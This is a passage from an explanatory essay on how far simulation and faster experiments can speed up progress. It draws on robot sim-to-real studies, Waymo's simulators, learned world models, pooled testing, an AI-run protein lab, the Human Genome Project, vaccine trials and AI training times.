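For walking, the simulator mainly has to model the robot's body, which engineers designed and can measure. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using thousands of simulated copies on one graphics card (*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground. Earlier controllers for rough terrain had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

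The simulated robots started on easy ground. Robots that crossed their patch of ground moved to steeper slopes or higher stairs, and those that covered less than half the required distance moved back to easier ground. The team varied the friction coefficient of the ground from 0.5 to 1.25, pushed each robot every ten seconds, and based the sensor noise on measurements of the real robot, ANYmal. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, which are hard to simulate, so a neural network predicted the force from each joint command. The policies then ran on the physical robot.

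Humanoids are harder to control because they have more joints and a smaller base. Seo and colleagues trained walking policies in simulation for two of them, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. During training, they varied the robots' mass, friction and response delay and pushed them repeatedly, as often as every one to three seconds in the harshest setting. Their reward function had fewer than ten terms, while earlier ones often had more than 20. The physical G1 also performed a dance of over two minutes, using a policy trained on four larger cards. These hardware tests were demonstrations without a count of falls.

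In *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a walking policy in simulation, where the program knows the exact shape of the ground. The policy learned to infer the terrain from the robot's own movements. A full-sized physical humanoid then crossed 30-centimetre steps and slopes of 26.5 degrees without cameras or further training.

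A walking policy has frequent chances to recover from errors. If a foot lands a centimetre too low, the next step can make up for it. Random pushes in simulation also prepare the robot for disturbances that nobody modelled, since a gust, a bump and a loose tile can all upset its balance in much the same way.

Robots trained in simulation still need physical trials. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, run it on the robot, find something the simulator lacks, correct it and train again. If the physical test and the correction take an hour, cutting training from ten hours to 15 minutes shortens each cycle from 11 hours to an hour and a quarter, making it nearly nine times faster. Even instant training would make it only 11 times faster, because the test and correction would still take an hour.

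### Grasping and soft objects

In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The training system widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy performed well enough in the current range. OpenAI reported that the physical hand solved a fully scrambled cube in about one of every five attempts. Training took several months, according to Rudin and colleagues.

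Contact is difficult to simulate because a small error can change the outcome completely. For example, two fingers pressing on the sides of a cup, each with force F, can support a weight of at most 2 × μ × F, where μ is the friction coefficient. A 200-gram cup weighs about 1.96 newtons, so if each finger presses with 2 newtons, the cup stays up only when μ is at least 0.49. A simulator that sets μ to 0.55 would show a secure grip, but a real cup with a μ of 0.45 would fall, which is a permanent mistake of the kind the simulation lemma accounts for. Varying μ during training (domain randomization) would teach the policy to press harder, since 3 newtons is enough for any μ above 0.33, but a harder grip might crush a paper cup.

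*MolmoB0T* shows that simulation can still be enough for simple handling. The researchers generated 1.7 million demonstrations in more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes, varying the lighting, textures, friction and objects. They trained a policy, MolmoBot, to imitate these demonstrations. In 120 trials on a real arm, MolmoBot had to pick up and place objects it had not seen before, and it succeeded 79.2% of the time. The comparison policy, π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

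Much of that lead came from the network's design. The researchers also trained the older π0 design on their simulated data, and it reached only 46.5%. With that same design, training on simulated data still worked much better than training on real data. A second robot did less well with doors, grasping the handle in four of nine trials and opening the door in two, though hardware faults spoiled some attempts.

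Ropes and soft toys are even harder to simulate because they change shape as the robot handles them. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a simulator for such objects that produces realistic images. Its designers tested it on packing a toy, routing a rope and pushing a block. As training went on, success rates followed the same trend in simulation as on the real robot. One toy-packing policy was at its best after 5,000 training iterations and much worse after 7,000 in both settings. The simulated and real success rates sometimes differed, partly because each was based on only 16 to 27 trials.

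### Does success in simulation predict success on a robot?

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems both in a simulator and on a cheap 3D-printed arm, using 45 matching arrangements of household objects. The robot had to put objects in a bin, place one beside or between others, or move one in a given direction. Four of the systems were neural network policies fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to move the arm and used one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

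| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 (67%) | 24 (53%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 (56%) | 11 (24%) |
| π0.5 | 22 (49%) | 8 (18%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 (24%) | 7 (16%) |

The five systems rank in the same order in both columns. That would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so the simulator clearly contained useful information. But the last two systems are only one success apart on the real arm, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse their order.

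Every system succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Much of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the simulated bin nine times out of nine, but in the real bin only three times out of nine. The bin's weight was easy to correct, but only once someone noticed that it mattered. Hickok had also scaled down many of the larger objects in the simulator to 70–90% of their real size.

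The arm's 30-second limit allowed 900 steps for most tasks. Rudin and colleagues' walking robots practised for up to 1,000 steps at a time, so the simulation lemma gives a similar worst case for both. Task length therefore can't explain why walking transferred so well. An arm that knocks over a bin has usually failed for good, while a walking robot that slips can take another step.

In other experiments, policies did worse in simulation than in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that the policy π0 stacked dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated ones. *DREAM* (2026) found simulated success 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in nearly every comparison. One likely reason is that policies do best in the environment they trained in. Hickok's had learned these tasks from simulated images, while π0 comes from a line of policies that learned mostly from real ones. In both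 *SimFoundry*'s dish-stacking test and *DREAM*, the policies still ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality.

A simulator's ranking of policies is useful to an engineer with twenty candidates and time to test three, but it does not always hold in a new setting. Hickok cites a 2026 study with 1,115 real trials, in which the ranking from the well-known simulator SIMPLER agreed only weakly with the real one. *X2Real* reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, which leaves room for sizeable errors on single tasks. Ranking gets harder as the policies become more alike. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulator and robot can make it hard to turn simulated gains into real ones.

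The language-model agent also spent more time computing than moving, the reverse of the usual pattern. A typical run took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone, and the arm held still while the model computed. Faster computation would therefore shorten the physical task for this system.

### Adding real demonstrations

Many teams train on simulated and real demonstrations together, known as co-training. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

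L = α × L_sim + (1 − α) × L_real

L_sim and L_real measure how badly the policy imitates the simulated and real demonstrations, and α is the chance that a training example comes from the simulator. When α is 1, the policy trains only on simulated data. Teams often set α only slightly below 1 because they have far more simulated examples than real ones.

Adding simulated data can improve success rates greatly when real data is scarce. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) reports that adding simulated demonstrations to real ones raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2% across six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. One policy's success rate at closing a door rose from 10% to 100%. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) also uses recordings of people doing the task with their own hands. With 80 real robot demonstrations, a policy trained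 on both simulated and human data succeeded in 75% of trials under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 45% for a method that left out the simulated data.

*Zero-HLM* (2026) instead tests whether real data improves a policy that already has good simulated data. Its humanoid tasks combine moving around with squatting, picking up, carrying and kicking. On the first task, a policy trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, while one trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone did better. The researchers suspect that visual differences between the real and simulated images hurt performance. With 20 trials per task, this is weak evidence that real data hurts, but it suggests that adding real data will not always help.

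### Lee's case against simulation

Timothy B. Lee makes a more general objection in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He was answering a reader who thought an AI could master real-world problems by practising against itself in a simulation of physics, as AlphaZero mastered chess by playing itself. Lee replies that simulated chess is the same game as real chess, but driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one.

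He first argues that building a realistic simulator requires real data. Waymo, the robotaxi company, could check its simulator against millions of miles of recorded driving. A government planning an invasion cannot run practice invasions, and it cannot work out from physics how many troops the other side has or how good their morale is.

Second, he argues that people are too complicated to simulate. He writes that a simulator would have to model a police officer's brain as well as the body to reproduce the officer directing traffic. Running a company or negotiating a contract depends even more on predicting what other people will do.

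The third concerns failures that nobody has foreseen. A rocket simulator has to leave out most of the detail, and engineers can safely choose what to leave out only if they know how rockets fail. If they know how fuel sloshes in its tank, they can simply fix the rocket, but if they overlook the sloshing when they design the rocket, they will probably overlook it in the simulator too.

The robot experiments support some of this. Hickok's bin is a small example of the third argument, since more simulated practice with the heavy bin would not have revealed the problem. Random pushes offer partial protection against unknown causes with familiar effects, but they would not reveal a missing item on a launch checklist. The first argument needs qualifying, because MolmoBot learned to move objects without any recordings of real robots. It still depended on earlier real data, since it started from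 a network trained on large collections of images and text and used an existing physics engine. But much of that data was general knowledge that did not have to be collected again for each task.

### Waymo since 2021

Lee used Waymo to show both the value and the limits of simulation. In 2021 the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee noted that its cars already crashed less often than the average human driver. But they had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters, and they did not carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver.

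Waymo's mileage and service have both grown. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles but does not make clear over what period. If that is the running total, real driving has grown faster than simulated driving. In November 2025, Waymo announced that it was opening freeway rides to the public in three areas, so the limit on freeway rides, at least, was temporary. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the service covered ten cities by February 2026.

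Axios also quotes Waymo's claim that, over 127 million miles, its cars had a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. The figure comes from the company's own peer-reviewed research.

Waymo's approach to police officers suggests that the requirement in Lee's second argument is too strict. The company uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes such as an officer giving hand signals after a collision. The model is too slow to steer the car, so it passes hints to a faster system. It learned from recorded data what people's actions usually mean, so nobody had to simulate the officer's brain. Waymo gives no success rate for these situations, so they may still cause trouble.

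Engineers can simulate traffic without modeling complete human minds. The simplest method is to replay a recorded scene, in which the other cars repeat their original movements even if the robotaxi now brakes. Waymo instead uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the robotaxi. This requires a good guess at how a driver will respond over the next few seconds, which is much easier than predicting how a negotiation will end.

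Waymo largely agrees with Lee on the first argument. Its last lesson is that there is "no substitute" for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because they reveal situations that simulations may miss. Waymo has a commercial reason to stress the value of those miles, since it has more of them than almost anyone. But it also has the most to gain from replacing them with computation, yet it still drives millions of miles a week.

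Real-world driving is also a slow way to measure how often rare events happen. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than this. A major change to the software could make some of the earlier miles irrelevant. Engineers can simulate a rare event as often as they like, but they also have to check the simulator's accuracy. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, told Axios that this checking requires real-world tests and that companies are not doing enough of them. Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, but it uses its own scoring method.

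### Simulators learned from recordings

The strongest reply to Lee is that engineers no longer have to write the simulator. A world model, like the one behind SkyDreamer, learns from recordings and can pick up patterns that no engineer specified, including how people tend to behave.

Waymo (2026) built a simulator on top of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo then trained it further to produce readings from lidar, the laser sensor on its cars. The simulator can generate scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, and can convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would have sensed. This weakens the claim that a company must record an event before it can simulate it, since other people's videos may contain something similar. But a simulated tornado that looks right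 may still push a car in the wrong way, because video alone contains little direct information about forces.

World models can also test robot policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares four types of policy in a learned simulator and on a real robot, in tasks that include routing a rope and sweeping a pile of objects. Simulated and real scores were correlated, with the simulated scores slightly higher. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, over 90 sessions each. The world model predicted a video of each session from the first image and the policy's actions, and a language model judged whether the task had succeeded. The actions seem to have come from runs the robots had already made. If so, the test shows that the model can predict outcomes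 accurately, but not that it could have replaced those runs.

World models have a recurring fault: they predict success when the robot fails. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction stated that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model's video showed a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data that consists mostly of successes. In an example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a basket made a policy fail almost every time in the reference environment, but the world model still predicted frequent success. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that its model made errors mainly when the robot was interacting with objects, which conventional simulators also handle poorly. The language model that scored its videos also sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed.

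The main fix is to train the model on failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) cut one model's excess optimism by 12.4 percentage points by training it on recent failures of the policy being tested, but this also lowered the scores of actions that actually succeeded. The paper's physical evidence covers two objects on one robot, and better predictions did not reliably improve control. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points by training on what would have happened after different actions. It compared predictions with results from a conventional simulator, so how closely they match results on real hardware is unknown.

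The simulation lemma also applies to world models. Waymo says longer scenes are harder to keep stable, as would be expected if errors accumulate. Lobel and Parr's limit cannot be improved for simulators in general, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress has to come from how engineers train the simulator. For example, if a policy never goes near the edge of the table, the model does not need to predict accurately what happens there. But an improving policy keeps reaching new situations, and the model then needs data about them.

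So far, learned world models make much better use of real data but still need it. They let a robot benefit from recordings made for other purposes, which can save a great deal of physical work. They help less with local facts that no recording contains. A model trained on recordings of a million kitchens might predict that a plastic bin is light, which would have helped Hickok's robots, but a robot would still have to push a particular closed bin to find out whether it is empty or full of bricks.

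## How far can laboratory and clinical experiments be sped up?

No simulator of a cell or a patient is accurate enough to replace most biological experiments the way drone simulators replaced practice flights. Biologists who want faster answers mostly have to speed up the experiments themselves. They can run many at once, combine several questions in one test, measure something that responds sooner, or build faster apparatus. Trials of new medicines already use several of these methods and still take months or years.

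### Testing many candidates at once

Running tests in parallel helps most when each candidate has a fair chance of success. If each one works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n candidates works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's own Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and that more than 20% of the designs succeeded. At a 20% success rate, a laboratory that tested ten designs at once would have an 89% chance of at least one success in the first round. If it tested one design at a time, it would need five rounds on average to get a success.

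However, designs for the same target tend to fail together. The success rate was 90% for the easiest target and zero for the hardest, although researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. When every design for a target fails, a bigger batch of similar designs is unlikely to help, so someone has to work out what went wrong and run a second round.

### Finding one positive sample among 1,024

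Pooling means mixing material from several samples and testing the mixture. If exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, ten tests can find it, and all ten can run at the same time.

A technician numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as a string of ten 0s and 1s. The first pool gets a drop from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second gets a drop from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each pool contains 512 samples. Sample 613 is 1001100101 in binary, so it goes into pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10. If those five pools test positive and the other five test negative, sample 613 has the virus. Ten yes-or-no results can form 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, one for each sample, so nine tests would not be enough.

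A laboratory could instead test half the samples, then half of whichever half contains the virus, and keep halving. That also takes ten tests, but each can start only after the previous result is known. If a test takes a day, pooling by binary digits gives the answer in one day instead of ten.

The method fails if two samples are positive. Suppose the virus is in samples 1 and 2, whose binary numbers end in 01 and 10. The last two pools test positive, which is the pattern for sample 3, so the laboratory would diagnose a healthy person and miss both infected ones. There are 523,776 possible pairs of positive samples, so even a perfect scheme for finding two would need at least 19 tests. If 1% of the samples were positive, a pool of 512 would contain about five of them on average. More than 99% of such pools would test positive, so the results would reveal almost nothing.

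Smaller pools work better in that case. In 1943 the economist Robert Dorfman proposed testing pooled blood from army recruits for syphilis, then retesting each person in any positive pool. With 1% of people infected and pools of 11, his method needs about 200 tests for 1,024 people, in two rounds instead of one.

Test results can also be wrong. If each test has a 5% chance of error, all ten are right only 60% of the time, and a single error would lead the laboratory to the wrong sample without warning. Four extra pools, chosen like the check digits in an error-correcting code, let the laboratory correct any single error and raise the chance of a right answer to 85%. Mixing also dilutes the virus 512-fold. A PCR test doubles the genetic material in each cycle, so it would need nine more cycles to detect the same infection, and a weak infection might go undetected.

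Doctors can test several treatments against one shared comparison group. The British RECOVERY trial did this for COVID-19 in 2020, and in about three months it found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients.

### Measuring something that responds sooner

A proxy is a measurement that stands in for a slower one. For example, patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, care most about how long and how well they will live, but trials often measure forced vital capacity instead. This is the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath, and it can show a change within weeks.

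A drug may improve the proxy without helping the patient. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a mid-stage trial of the drug bexotegrast. After 12 weeks of treatment, a scan that detects scar protein in the lungs gave a 20% weaker signal, and patients on the drug lost less lung capacity. But in 2025 the drug's maker ended a larger trial early because patients taking it had more disease-related problems than those on placebo.

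Researchers can trust a proxy only after comparing it with the real outcome, which takes at least one slow study. They can then use the proxy to test later products faster. By 2022, regulators had enough experience with COVID-19 vaccines to authorise updated boosters largely on antibody levels, without waiting for people in a new trial to fall ill.

### A laboratory run by a language model

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a laboratory that used both parallel tests and proxies. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed experiments to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA and cell contents instead of in living cells. Robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the experiments.

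GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, usually with 78 mixtures in four copies each. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then combined the ingredients, kept the plates warm, measured the results and sent them to GPT-5 for the next round. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure the yield from its brightness. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Running them one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken about 82 years, but the project took six months.

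The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that another group had reported in 2025, and gave 27% more protein per litre. It is hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed to this. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that the biggest improvement came in the round when GPT-5 first had internet access and the other group's paper, but the staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract.

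Those two ingredients made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new mixtures used less of both, and the staff appear to have fixed the amounts in advance for nearly all the mixtures. If the best mixture had contained the old amounts and produced the same yield, it would have cost roughly $530 per gram, a saving of 24%. Smith and colleagues also did not test an ordinary optimisation program with the same robots, so their results cannot show whether a language model was the best choice.

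The project depended on two proxies, and neither was fully reliable. The first was the plates, whose tiny wells let in less oxygen than the test tubes used for the final comparison. Among the six finalists, the mixture with the lowest cost in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells, and the one with the highest yield in the wells came fifth in tubes. Yields in the wells varied a lot between copies, so some of this may be chance. The second proxy was the green protein. When the team tried one of the finalists on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six of them, though a more sensitive test detected nine.

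The chemical reactions took little of the six months. If all the plates in a round incubated together, six rounds of 20 hours would take five days, or about 3% of the total. Some plates needed only six hours in a shaking incubator, while others were left to incubate for up to 30 because the laboratory was busy. Smith and colleagues do not say how the rest of the time was spent, but they describe a lot of work by people. Early on, copies of the same mixture often gave results that varied by more than 40%, and the staff had to reformulate several ingredients before the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought new chemicals that GPT-5 suggested, wrote the robots' instructions, and loaded and unloaded supplies.

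Much of that work might go faster next time, since the instructions already exist. The last three rounds took two months, compared with four for the first three. If everything except the incubation became instant, the project would be about 36 times as fast. That would require robots that can deal with a clogged dispenser or a cloudy solution, and OpenAI says such practical details still need experienced operators.

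### How the Human Genome Project finished early

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Human Genome Project as an example of what happens when capable people keep looking for and removing bottlenecks. According to the supplement, the project was expected to take 15 years and $3 billion but finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and most of the genome was mapped in the final two years with improved methods and equipment.

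The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and finished in April 2003, two and a half years early, for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Congress had been told to expect a cost of about $3 billion and completion by the end of 2005, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), an announcement by NHGRI, the American government's genome institute.

The claim about the final two years is less accurate. By June 2000, nearly three years before the end, the project had a draft covering 90% of the part of the genome that contains genes. Much of the reading took place in the 15 months before that. Only 28% of the draft met the final standard of less than one error in 10,000 letters, so most of the finished sequence did come later. After the draft, researchers reduced the gaps from about 150,000 to fewer than 400 and extended the average unbroken stretch from 81,900 letters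 to 27 million.

New machines made a large difference, though NHGRI does not estimate how large. In the early 1990s technicians poured slabs of gel by hand and loaded each DNA sample onto them. The capillary sequencers sold from the late 1990s used thin tubes, loaded the samples automatically and could run for most of a day with little attention. But other things changed at about the same time. Large centres took over most of the work, software for assembling the fragments improved, and a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome first. The project finished its 15-year plan in twelve and a half years, a speed-up of 1.2 times, but its planners had counted on better technology from the beginning, so that figure measures only how far progress exceeded their expectations.

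The longer history is better evidence for the supplement's argument. The first human genome took more than a decade to read, and a modern machine can read one in a day or two. This kind of bottleneck can shrink by a factor of thousands because a faster instrument helps everyone who uses it afterwards. But the speedup took decades of engineering. According to the 2003 announcement, existing technology could not reliably read the regions in the remaining gaps. Scientists did not publish a complete human genome until 2022, when they had machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

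### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme

Cheap sequencing has filled public databases with genes that nobody has studied, and searching them needs no new experiment. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude made through such a search "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes.

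Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of Claude took 21 hours to search more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, for unusual ones. They narrowed these down to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One copy noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic claims that Claude recognised it as part of a larger system. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the company's estimate that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such an analysis. Together, the 950 copies worked for about 20,000 hours, which would take one copy more than two years without a break.

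A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same systems for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022 and the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but had not published the work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had also shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with Claude. He feared that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to the transcripts.

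NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre told CNN he thought it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to another scientist quoted by Scripps News. A full record of the prompts and the search would help settle this, but The Irish Times says the scientists did not describe their precise prompts.

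If Claude had already absorbed Mestre's findings, or if the prompts pointed towards them, the 21 hours do not measure how long the discovery takes. If Claude searched independently, the result is good evidence that AI can do weeks of database work in a day, since it picked out something that specialists had thought worth years of study. Either way, comparing 21 hours with four years would be wrong, because Mestre found the enzymes at the start of his four years and spent the rest studying them, among other work.

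Anthropic has only begun to study the system. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks. The team reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, which produced similar molecules. They have not shown whether the enzyme is active, what the system does or whether it could edit genes, and answering those questions will take slow laboratory work.

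### Why a vaccine designed in two days took eleven months

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows that designing a vaccine quickly can matter little when testing is slow. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. They could work so quickly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses.

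| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Small trials and preparing the large one | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 27 July–16 November | 112 |
| Further results and authorisation | 16 November–18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342, or 0.6%. The work in the other 340 days was already extremely fast for vaccine development. The American government paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so manufacturing and testing could happen at the same time.

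The large trial was event-driven, which means that its length depended on how quickly participants fell ill. About 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers waited for enough cases to compare the two groups. For an effective vaccine, nearly all the cases are in the placebo group, so roughly

time = events needed / (participants on placebo × incidence)

If 15,000 people are on placebo and 2% of them fall ill each year, it takes half a year to reach 150 cases. Doubling the placebo group to 30,000 halves the wait to three months. Moderna planned its main analysis for 151 cases. The disease was spreading fast, and people in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of nearly 6% a year. At that rate, 15,000 people would produce 151 cases in a little over two months.

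Part of the trial would have taken just as long with more people. Participants had their second dose 28 days after the first, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least 14 days after that, so it excluded any case in the six weeks after a participant's first dose. Regulators also wanted at least two months of safety follow-up after the second dose for half the participants.

A more effective vaccine can have a shorter trial. At Moderna's first analysis, 90 of the 95 cases were in the placebo group. A useless vaccine would almost never produce such a lopsided result, so there was little need to wait for all 151 cases. The researchers would have needed many more cases for a vaccine that prevented only half of them. Better thinking at the design stage can therefore shorten the trial by far more than the two days the design took.

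Researchers can also raise the incidence by deliberately infecting volunteers in a challenge trial. If most of the people on placebo catch the disease, a few dozen participants and a few weeks may be enough. British researchers began infecting volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021, but for safety they chose healthy young adults, and results from such people are poor evidence of how well a vaccine protects the elderly. Small trials are also bad at detecting rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 5,000, researchers need to vaccinate about 15,000 people.

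Enrolling more people in a trial does not reveal delayed side effects any sooner. If a side effect appears a year after vaccination, even a trial of a million people takes a year to detect it. Researchers might find an early warning sign in the blood, but they would need at least one study lasting a year to learn whether the sign was reliable.

### Rentosertib after its first 18 months

AI has sped up early drug discovery more clearly than clinical trials. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein TNIK as a target for treating pulmonary fibrosis, then to generate a drug that blocks it, now called rentosertib. Going from the choice of target to a compound ready for the safety studies that come before human trials took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal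 AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. However, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months is the company's own figure, and the comparison is with an industry average rather than a similar project without AI.

After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial, an early test in patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial's design, in which researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Because the three schedules shared one placebo group, the researchers needed about 71 patients instead of the roughly 107 that three separate trials would have required.

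Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The difference of nearly 119 millilitres is promising, since TechBio 3.0 puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80. But each group had only about 18 people, and the published 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably, at 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Judging by those intervals, a trial would need about 36 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

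Insilico named the compound as its candidate in early 2021 and published the trial results in mid-2025. The 12 weeks of treatment were about 5% of that time. The rest included animal safety studies, the first human trials, approvals, recruitment and analysis. Some of these steps have to happen in order, because doctors need to know a drug is safe in healthy people before giving it to patients for months. Others, such as finding hospitals and patients, depend more on money and organisation.

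Better prediction could speed up drug development even if every trial took as long as before. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If AI doubled that proportion, the same number of trials would produce twice as many new drugs, although each drug would still take just as long to reach patients. Rentosertib's early results are a small piece of evidence that AI can choose promising drugs, but one drug that has not finished its trials is not enough to estimate their success rate.

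### Waits set by money, rules, machines and biology

The prospects for a faster experiment depend on what is causing the wait:

| Set by | Example | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A factory starts making a vaccine only after the trial succeeds | Paying for doses that may go to waste |
| Rules | Regulators ask for two months of safety follow-up | Accepting less evidence, or better evidence from elsewhere |
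| Machines | Sequencers in 2003 could not read some parts of the genome | New instruments, which take time to build |
| Biology | A side effect appears after a year | A reliable early sign, if one exists |

Funding delays can shrink quickly when the stakes are high enough, as they did in 2020. Governments can also change rules within weeks, but some rules require waiting because biological effects take time to appear. Regulators asked for two months of follow-up because most serious vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks of a dose, and a shorter period would have missed some.

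AI can speed up experiments most directly by designing instruments and running laboratories around the clock, but a new instrument still needs physical tests. Scripps News quotes Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, as saying that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

Biological waits also depend on what people choose to make. Moderna's vaccine required 28 days between doses, but Johnson & Johnson developed one that needed only a single dose. Waits are hardest to avoid when the delay is what researchers are studying. A drug meant to prevent dementia in people who take it from age 50 may need decades of follow-up, unless researchers find a proxy for dementia they can trust.

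## Does AI research itself have to wait for experiments?

AI experiments run on computers, so nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients, as in drug development. But most of them consist of training a neural network, which takes time and many scarce chips. A company with a thousand promising ideas and enough chips to test ten has the same problem as DeBardeleben's materials programme, which had more candidates than places on the instrument schedule.

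The length of a training run is roughly

training time = calculations needed / (number of chips × calculations per second on each chip)

Suppose a large model needs 10^26 calculations, and a company has 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. The run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Doubling the number of chips would roughly halve that time, but only up to a point, because each training step starts from the network that the previous step produced.

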